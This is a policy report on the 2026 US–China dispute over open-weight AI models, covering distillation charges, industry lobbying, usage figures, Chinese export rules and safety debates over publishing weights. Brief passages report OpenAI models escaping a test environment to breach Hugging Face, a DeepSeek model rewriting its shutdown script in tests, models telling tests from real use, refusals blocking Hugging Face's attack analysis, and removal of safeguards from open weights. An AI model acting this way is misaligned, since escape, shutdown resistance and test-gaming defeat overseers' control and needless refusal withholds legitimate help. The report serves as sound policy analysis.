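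According to Fedasiuk's summary, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* on 20 July that licensing and containing open models would violate the free-market principles behind American innovation. OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* includes what appears to be the opening of Gurley's article. According to that passage, Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public at valuations near $1 trillion, which rest on the promise of extraordinary profit margins. Free models threaten those margins, in this account, and lobbyists are presenting what is really "proper competition" as a security threat.

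The savings depend heavily on the model. Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July, assuming nine input tokens for every output token, and found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's best model, and prices per token don't reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. But Artificial Analysis's costs per task, which account for this, also vary widely, and K3 is only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol.

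A ban would therefore do most harm to companies that run large volumes of simple work on the cheapest Chinese models. A start-up that uses K3 could switch to a closed model without a ruinous increase in cost. But customers might lose more than current prices suggest, because competition from open weights probably holds down the price of closed models too. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which the industry would welcome.

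### Control over data and systems

Companies also want protection from decisions made by their suppliers. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market for a time. Customers who had built on those models had to find a replacement, which they would not have needed if they had been running downloaded weights. The Little Tech Association adds that factories and defence suppliers, like hospitals, need models they can adapt and run on their own secure networks.

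Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gave an example in July of why open models are useful, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. When the company tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself, Axios reported. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes customers of the hosting company Baseten who left closed services because of usage limits and prices, and because they could not own the weights or check how a model had changed.

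The privacy benefit is smaller for a model as large as K3, because most users have to send their data to a hosting company, though they can still change hosts without changing models. These arguments also support open weights in general, and an American model would serve as well as a Chinese one if it were good enough.

### How many American companies use Chinese weights

American use of Chinese models is growing rapidly by several measures, but none shows what share of all American AI use runs on Chinese weights. The highest figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. According to Sina, Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used there rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to 46% in mid-2026. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) puts the share at almost 60%, perhaps because it covers a different period.

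OpenRouter attracts customers who compare models and prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They also leave out models that companies run on their own machines, which makes open weights look less common than they are. Token counts are a poor measure of spending, since a cheap model can process far more text for the same money. OpenRouter's total traffic roughly quadrupled over the same period, so the use of American models there may well have grown even as their share fell.

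The change was even faster on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, where open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The report warns against treating one service as the whole market. Both figures are for single days and include American and European open-weight models.

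The Little Tech Association cites a survey of Y Combinator founders in which nearly half the companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The great majority of those companies used American hosting companies or their own hardware. The survey is better evidence of dependence than traffic data because it concerns working products. But young companies funded by one investor aren't representative of American business, and the figure again covers open-weight models from every country.

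Chinese developers have also overtaken American ones in downloads of open models, according to Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*. But a download may serve millions of users or none, and one company may download the same model many times. The 80% in the title is an estimate by partners at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that signed the open letter.

By contrast, a survey of businesses by Menlo Ventures (2025), which invests in Anthropic, found that DeepSeek handled just 1% of companies' production AI work, compared with 32% for Anthropic and 9% for Meta's Llama. The survey is too old to count against the 2026 figures, and DeepSeek is only one Chinese developer. But it suggests that the Chinese share can be much lower when a measure includes established companies that buy directly from closed developers.

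Evidence from individual companies is more concrete, but much of it concerns plans. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash, the food delivery company, intends to keep sensitive work with an American provider and move routine data analysis to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, which opposes reliance on Chinese models, Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for its Copilot Cowork assistant. Replit tested K3 and found it "pretty exceptional" at design. The American host Fireworks AI offers DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models. Activant Capital names Cursor, Notion, Perplexity and Shopify as users of fine-tuned models, but does not identify the base models.

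The claim that many American start-ups would have to rebuild their products looks sound. Doshi's forecast of hundreds of failures is much less certain, because none of these measures counts the companies that could not switch to another model.

### Foreign users and American alternatives

The argument that restrictions would drive users to foreign models depends on what the government restricts. If it limited American open-weight releases, developers around the world who want open weights would have little choice but to use foreign ones, most of them Chinese. If it instead banned Chinese weights inside the United States, American companies would lose models that their foreign competitors could still use, and those models would keep spreading elsewhere because copying them costs almost nothing.

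The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would prevent American researchers and government evaluators from examining the models while everyone else still could. This would happen only if a ban covered research as well as commercial use.

Some senators have raised a related concern about closed models. Fortune quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as warning that if Washington can withdraw leading American models with little notice, customers around the world "will plan around that uncertainty", for example by adopting Chinese systems as a precaution. Neither the senators nor the companies estimate how many users would switch.

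Both letters call for stronger American open-weight models. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for them, counted about 20 American laboratories releasing high-quality models in November 2025, roughly as many as in China. But many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences, so they had less influence. According to Gradient Flow, Nvidia has taken over much of Meta's former role as the leading American open-weight developer with its Nemotron models. On 27 July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open research and seek regulatory support for open models. Its founding members include SpaceX's AI division and Thinking Machines.

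Raschka estimates that Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American release of 2026, trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. An American company that lost access to Chinese weights in December would therefore have fallen back about three months. The argument that American builders have no substitute was stronger in July, before Ergo existed. Ergo may still cost more to run than the smaller Chinese models, which the estimate does not measure.

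### Commercial interests

Nearly all the companies in this dispute stand to gain from the policy they recommend. The table groups the 25 original signatories of the 24 July letter by their main interest in open weights, though several belong in more than one row.

| Main interest | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Sell chips or computers that run models | Dell Technologies, Nvidia |
| Host or distribute models | Hugging Face, Microsoft |
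| Build products that can use other developers' models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Develop open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
| Invest in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Less direct interest | American Innovators Network, Arena, Linux Foundation, Mariana Minerals, Mozilla |

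Nvidia has the plainest interest in keeping open weights unrestricted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a July interview that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. He also argued that relying on a single model would leave the world fragile, according to ifeng's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026). On 24 July he shared the open letter in his first post on X, Lichtenberg (2026) reported. Huang has also said that cheap models will widen the use of AI and so increase demand for chips, according to 华侨网. Forlini adds that Anthropic and OpenAI want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, which would make companies that run open models more important customers for Nvidia.

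Other businesses benefit when models become cheaper. In Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides Management later signed the letter, said lower margins for model developers would help every other part of the industry, from power companies to software makers. Gurley had been blunter in June, telling Newcomer that "anyone not at the model layer" wanted customers to spread their spending. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* makes a similar point about Palantir, which wants to keep model developers from coming between it and its business customers.

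The signatories' supporters reply that closed developers also have money at stake, since cheap open models reduce their margins. Amodei denies that Anthropic is protecting its business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Restrictions could also hurt closed developers if higher prices slowed AI adoption. Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

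OpenAI's signature looks more surprising, since it sells closed models and accuses Chinese companies of copying them. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears government control over which models companies may offer, after having to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". But OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to defending Chinese models. Arcee AI, Reflection and other open-weight developers outside China also gave up little, and they could gain customers if Washington banned only their Chinese competitors. The 270 signatures are therefore good evidence of opposition to restricting open weights in general, but weaker evidence that all these companies would oppose a ban limited to Chinese models.

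## The position of the Chinese government and Chinese developers

Like the signatories of the 24 July letter, the Chinese government defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique. Unlike them, it also rejects the accusations against Chinese companies altogether. The companies have said very little. Beijing encourages them to publish weights, but since October 2026 it has been preparing export rules that could stop some releases.

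### The official replies

In China's first response to the White House's April memorandum, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry responded more fully on 27 July, after American officials had accused Moonshot and threatened sanctions. It accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Express Tribune's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

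China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also calling distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These claims are compatible, since a Chinese company can distil its own models or another developer's open-weight ones, but the fact that distillation is widespread would not support the denial.

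The commerce ministry gave its fullest response on 9 September, the day after American security agencies issued their joint advisory. According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), a spokesperson said the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that helps developing countries catch up. The ministry accused Washington of attacking distillation to protect an American monopoly on computing power and data, and of using security agencies to serve a few companies. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique".

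Most of the accusers would agree that distillation is a neutral technique. They complain about false identities, resellers and breaches of their terms. The ministry came closest to answering this complaint in a passage on user agreements. It said some American companies abuse their strong position by imposing unfair terms, such as broad regional restrictions, and that the accusations seem to give those terms official support. The English version in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) leaves this passage out.

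That is an argument against the terms, but it does not show that Chinese companies followed them. Regional restrictions also explain only part of the dispute, because the main American developers forbid customers in every country from using their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic says resellers use stolen payment cards and login details, which unfair terms would not excuse.

The foreign ministry's reply to the advisory was more general. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that Mao did not address the allegations against particular companies,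 the account of how they routed their requests, or the claim that teams shared subscriptions bought in bulk. The commerce ministry's longer statement did not address them either.

Beijing has a stronger case when it questions the evidence. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the advisory provided none. Outsiders can't check most of the advisory's allegations, nor can they check the Chinese denials without the companies' training data.

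### The charge that American companies distil Chinese models

The commerce ministry in turn accuses American developers of distillation. On 27 July it said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", as quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In September it added that American companies disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports. It did not name a company or a report.

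The charge is true of at least one large American company. Nvidia trained its 2025 Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers from DeepSeek R1, and said so in its technical report. But DeepSeek had published R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to distil it. A company that runs downloaded weights needs no account with the developer, so the licence determines what it may do with the answers. An American company could still break a stricter licence, for example by selling access to Kimi K3 without the agreement that Moonshot requires of large hosts. The ministry has not alleged such a breach.

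The double-standard argument loses most of its force because a company that distils R1 has the developer's permission, while a company that distils Claude through false accounts does not. The ministry argues that China opens its models to American companies and gets accusations in return, but giving a model away does not give a developer the right to train on a competitor's closed one. The double-standard argument is stronger against anyone who treats distillation itself as theft, since American developers would then be guilty too.

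Americans have also trained models on the outputs of closed models. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, and the researchers released Alpaca for non-commercial use only. Alpaca was an academic project, described openly and far smaller than the campaigns that Anthropic alleges. A stronger example for the ministry would be an American company secretly doing this on a large scale to a Chinese rival's closed service, but the ministry has not pointed to one.

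### Replies from the accused companies

In July, Moonshot denied the accusation about K3. The German broadcaster DW (2026) reported that Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper, *National Business Daily*, that the model's performance came from original improvements to its underlying architecture. This agrees with Moonshot's published claims about efficiency. But a developer can improve its architecture and also distil a rival's model, so evidence of architectural improvements is not evidence against distillation. The denial also predates Anthropic's September accusation that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

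ABC News reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory. On 10 September, Stan knew of no public rebuttal of the advisory's details from those four companies or from MiniMax and StepFun, the other two it names. Stan's observation does not cover SenseTime or Xiaomi, which the advisory does not name. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to say little whatever it has done.

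An anonymous account of why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November, is harder to reconcile with the official denials. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.ai relied on other developers' models enough that losing their answers slowed its work. The claim comes from a single source, and Z.ai did not immediately comment.

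### The threat of countermeasures

In September the commerce ministry repeated its threat to take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies in the name of fighting distillation. As of early December, Beijing does not appear to have taken any that it linked to distillation.

It did retaliate over other disputes during the year:

- **June:** China put 10 American organisations on an export-restriction list and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. MOFCOM (2026), the commerce ministry, presented this as a response to the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies".
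- **August:** China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and retaliated against seven American companies, among other steps. According to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from a Japanese export-control organisation, this answered American restrictions on foreign communications equipment and on imports linked to forced labour in Xinjiang.

The threat is therefore credible, though Beijing has not yet carried it out. In October the ministry promised "all necessary measures" after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also protested against sanctions on five Chinese companies, but those sanctions were unrelated to distillation. They concerned trade secrets that a former Google engineer had stolen, according to ChinaTechNews'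 *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish weights whether or not they distil American models. The simplest is to get their models widely used. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's releases and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into use around the world. Developers who build on Qwen may then buy cloud services from Alibaba, and foreigners who rely on Chinese models may think better of China. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' high prices, which may appeal to a Chinese government that resents American chip controls.

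Some evidence suggests that this has worked. Chen and Li report that Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones on the OpenRouter marketplace for 19 weeks in a row up to 6 September. Tencent's Hy4-preview led that week, with its use up 379% on the week before. A jump that large suggests the ranking of individual models can change quickly. OpenRouter's users also aren't representative.

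The shortage of computing power is another reason to publish weights. The chips a developer uses to answer customers' requests are unavailable for training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve many of those customers on their own chips. Moonshot, which had to stop taking subscriptions soon after it launched K3, relies on computing power abroad. An American rule of 19 November restricts that access. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access.

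But outside hosts also take revenue that the developer might have earned. Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which looks like an attempt to recover some of that revenue.

Publication also helps start-ups find staff and investors. According to Webster, other Chinese start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 what an open release could do for them. DeepSeek itself gives more public-spirited reasons. In a policy summary of 3 December 2026, it says open weights speed up academic research, support economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

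The Chinese state encourages open-weight releases. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The phrase "open source and openness" dates from China's national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed.

### Beijing's concern about control

Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both development and security in AI and has not decided how to balance them. A Chinese regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster disagrees with observers who took Xi's speech as a full endorsement of open weights, because the second of Xi's four points called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Xi also ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control.

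Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and so must have considered the risks acceptable. Webster thinks dissidents using downloaded models to evade censorship are unlikely to prompt a crackdown on such releases. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens online would still have to pass identity checks and surveillance, and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

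Before Xi spoke, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for AI technology theft, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (8 July 2026). Concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had added to the pressure for these measures.

The resulting proposal was milder for open weights than that report suggested. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026). *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reported the commerce ministry's explanation, including its assurance that the rules target no particular country. The table combines these two sources with a state-affiliated account's explanation of the data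 rules, reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

| Activity or technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access to a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the rules |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the rules |
| Open-source release of AI technology | Near-automatic licence |
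| Installation of a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed; easier on the company's own cloud |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted, whatever their size |
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law | Export ban |
| Tools that use AI to generate or mutate malicious code | Export ban |

The draft also restricts AI tools for finding software flaws, which fits Webster's view that cyberattacks worry Beijing more than dissent does. Because public technology is exempt, the government has to act before a developer publishes. A near-automatic licence would rarely prevent a release, but officials would know about the release in advance and could object.

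Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In the meantime, a temporary rule requires companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. On 22 October the state-affiliated account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". This may overstate what registration does, because the ministries' announcement describes it as supplying information and does not mention approval. The temporary rule has not stopped releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the rule took effect.

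DeepSeek has since adopted stricter rules of its own. Under its December policy, a model that passes the review for online use needs a separate approval before the company publishes its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model available and with leading closed models, which should help it judge how much a release would add to what people can already do. The two decisions differ because people can run a downloaded copy without the provider's filters. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters active and in 40% without them.

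## The safety arguments for and against publishing weights

Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and DeepSeek's separate approval for weights reflects this. The signatories of the 24 July letter, including Microsoft, concede the point. On the other side, Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, the July statement by Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". The dispute is about models that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has such a model.

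### The case against publication

In April 2025, outside testers found that a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

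A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. This favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, since a developer who delays by mistake can still publish later and loses only some months of benefits.

Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, and people have already shared thousands of text models altered in this way, according to Casper and colleagues. Most malicious users don't need the skill to do it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, that one professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. They add that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data also sometimes weakens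 its safeguards by accident.

Misuse of a published model is hard to detect because nobody sees all the requests to it. The developer also cannot fix every copy at once, because each company that has built on the model decides whether to install a corrected version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

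Few people who make these arguments want to end open weights altogether. Amodei rejects a ban, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the benefits of open weights alongside the risks.

### The case for publication

Outside researchers can examine published weights in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American start-up that published the Inkling models in July 2026, cites two safety findings that came from studying open weights. A single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses a request, and safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Developers of closed models can use these findings too. But weights show only part of how a model came about. Tracing a bias to its origin, for instance, usually requires the training data.

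Defenders can also adapt open-weight models. The winners of a cybersecurity contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into classifiers that detect harmful content. The 24 July signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, members of the company's alliance promise to find and repair vulnerabilities with open technologies.

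A closed developer can also give defenders early access without giving it to attackers, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. Hospitals and small companies outside the group get no direct help, but they benefit if a member repairs software they use.

Supporters of open weights also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. For example, someone could steal a closed model's weights without anyone outside the company knowing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but judged that some developers' security might not stop a sophisticated attacker. Open weights reduce dependence on a few models only if people use a variety of them. If thousands of products use the same two or three open-weight models, they share those models' flaws, and no company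 can fix them all.

The last argument is that publishing weights helps prevent the concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls this the clearest reason for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Only the developer of a closed model decides what it will and won't do, whereas anyone with an open model's weights can change its behaviour.

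Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether those governments publish their models, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. The pseudonymous danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, likewise considers publication secondary in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, arguing that the greatest danger is that leading laboratories will build AI that improves itself beyond human control. Even if this ranking is right, misuse of published weights would be no less harmful.

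### The marginal-risk framework

Much of this debate depends on what a release is compared with. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous microbe, that sounds alarming, but the release may add little if the same explanation is in a library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. One of their two worked examples was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically:

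1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst states who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws that let them into other people's systems.
2. **Describe the risk that exists without open models.** Attackers already had free tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software makers use the same tools to find flaws first, pay outsiders who report them, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
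4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with open models. Nor was it clear that a closed developer would stop them, because an attacker and a defender can make the same request.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders could use language models too, for example to make fuzzers test more of a program's code.
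6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically favour attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. In their other example, fake sexual images of real people, they found the marginal risk considerable, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though the omissions didn't make the studies wrong.

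The low estimate for software flaws is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos Preview is closed, but open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so an analyst in late 2026 has to redo steps 4 to 6. The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds for those with access to the strongest closed models, but it is much weaker for other defenders.

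Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How the comparison changes the answer

A new open-weight model adds to an attacker's abilities only where it outperforms the best tool the attacker can already use. That tool may be much weaker than the best existing model, because safeguards block some of what closed models can do. The table illustrates this with invented scores for hacking ability.

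| Situation | Best closed model | What attackers can get from it | Best weights already public | New weights | Added ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model well guarded | 100 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Closed model poorly guarded | 100 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| Equal weights already public | 100 | 40 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

In the first case, the new weights become the attackers' best tool, even though they are much less capable than the closed model. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of publishing weights. But a stronger closed model can reduce the harm if defenders have used it to fix the flaws that a model scoring 75 could find.

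In the second case, attackers gain no new ability, but they may still prefer the new weights because nobody can monitor their use or close their accounts. Cost and ease of use also matter.

Tse and colleagues propose lighter testing for models further below the closed frontier. But if the frontier models are well guarded, a model some way behind them can still give attackers something new. The proposal partly addresses this risk by also suspending any release that crosses fixed limits on dangerous abilities.

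Thinking Machines relied on the third case when it published Inkling. It judged that the release was unlikely to add material risk because models of comparable or greater strength in dangerous subjects were already available for download. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

That reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. If five developers each publish a model three points better than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, yet the best model available to attackers has improved by 15 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation. Developers could detect it by also comparing each new model with what was public a year or two earlier.

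The Little Tech Association's first principle instead compares publishing a model with offering the same model as an online service, which isolates the effect of publication. This comparison can show substantial added risk even when the weights of an equally capable model are already public, if the service would have been well guarded.

### Attackers, defenders and time

Giving attackers and defenders the same model may help attackers more, because they need to find only one usable flaw while defenders have to protect against all of them. But defenders can examine their own systems before anyone attacks, and one repair can protect millions of users. Each user has to install it, though, and many systems go unrepaired for a long time.

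Biology may favour attackers more strongly than software does, so an answer for software may not apply to it. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He presents this as a worry to test, not an established result.

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps defenders only if they use it to fix vulnerable systems. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is long enough to repair a browser but probably not to replace the old equipment in a hospital or power station. Defenders also need access to capable models during that time. In July, safeguards hindered a victim when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on it.

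### Restraint by one country

If American developers withhold their weights while Chinese developers publish theirs, malicious users can download the Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that American withdrawal would make the world less safe, and that the United States should develop safer open-weight models and share its methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks the two governments would agree on standards more easily if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable.

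A safer American model would protect honest users and companies that build on it, but attackers could still choose a less safe one. The plan therefore depends on Chinese developers adopting the same methods.

The technology investor David Sacks objects to required testing on similar grounds. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Amodei agrees that testing would have to include China to be effective, but thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

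Sacks seems too confident in his prediction. DeepSeek now reviews weights separately, and the Chinese government has drafted licensing rules for open releases. Neither amounts to independent safety testing, though, and the government could drop its draft.

A country that withholds weights does the most good when its models are stronger than any public ones, because this keeps new abilities from attackers until someone else catches up. It achieves almost nothing if equally strong weights are already public.

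### Staged release and testing

Many people on both sides support something between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. In staged release, a developer widens access in steps and can stop at any of them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, withholding the full version over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026) before publishing it later that year. Thinking Machines, whose founder Mira Murati was at OpenAI then, proposes the following kinds of access. A developer could skip some or change the order.

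| Access | Purpose | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Online service for selected defenders | Find and repair flaws before others can exploit them | Filters, monitoring and withdrawal |
| Hosted fine-tuning for selected defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Possession of the weights, monitoring and withdrawal |
| Internal access for selected safety researchers | Study how the model works and fails | Choice of who has access |
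| Online service for the public | Observe misuse while it is still possible to respond | Filters, monitoring and withdrawal |
| Published weights | Let anyone study, run and change the model | Almost none |

Z.ai also staged the release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, others then gained access through an online service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though Z.ai helped write their framework. Anthropic, a competitor, argued in late September that GLM-5.3 still posed a major risk of cyberattacks, *Media Monitor* reported. A staged release gives defenders time and produces evidence, but it doesn't make the final release safe.

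Deciding when to move to the next stage is harder. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model, one whose risk would be acceptable even if someone maliciously altered it. They should limit or stage access to yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends a comparable system in which stronger models face stricter conditions and some weights might go only to verified recipients. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also reject a simple choice between "open" and "closed". Thinking Machines admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step.

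Any such system relies on testing, and tests for published weights have to be tougher than those for a closed service. The developer must measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it for harmful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends such additional testing before every open-weight release, and Anthropic wants safety testing to be mandatory. But some models can now tell a test from real use, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

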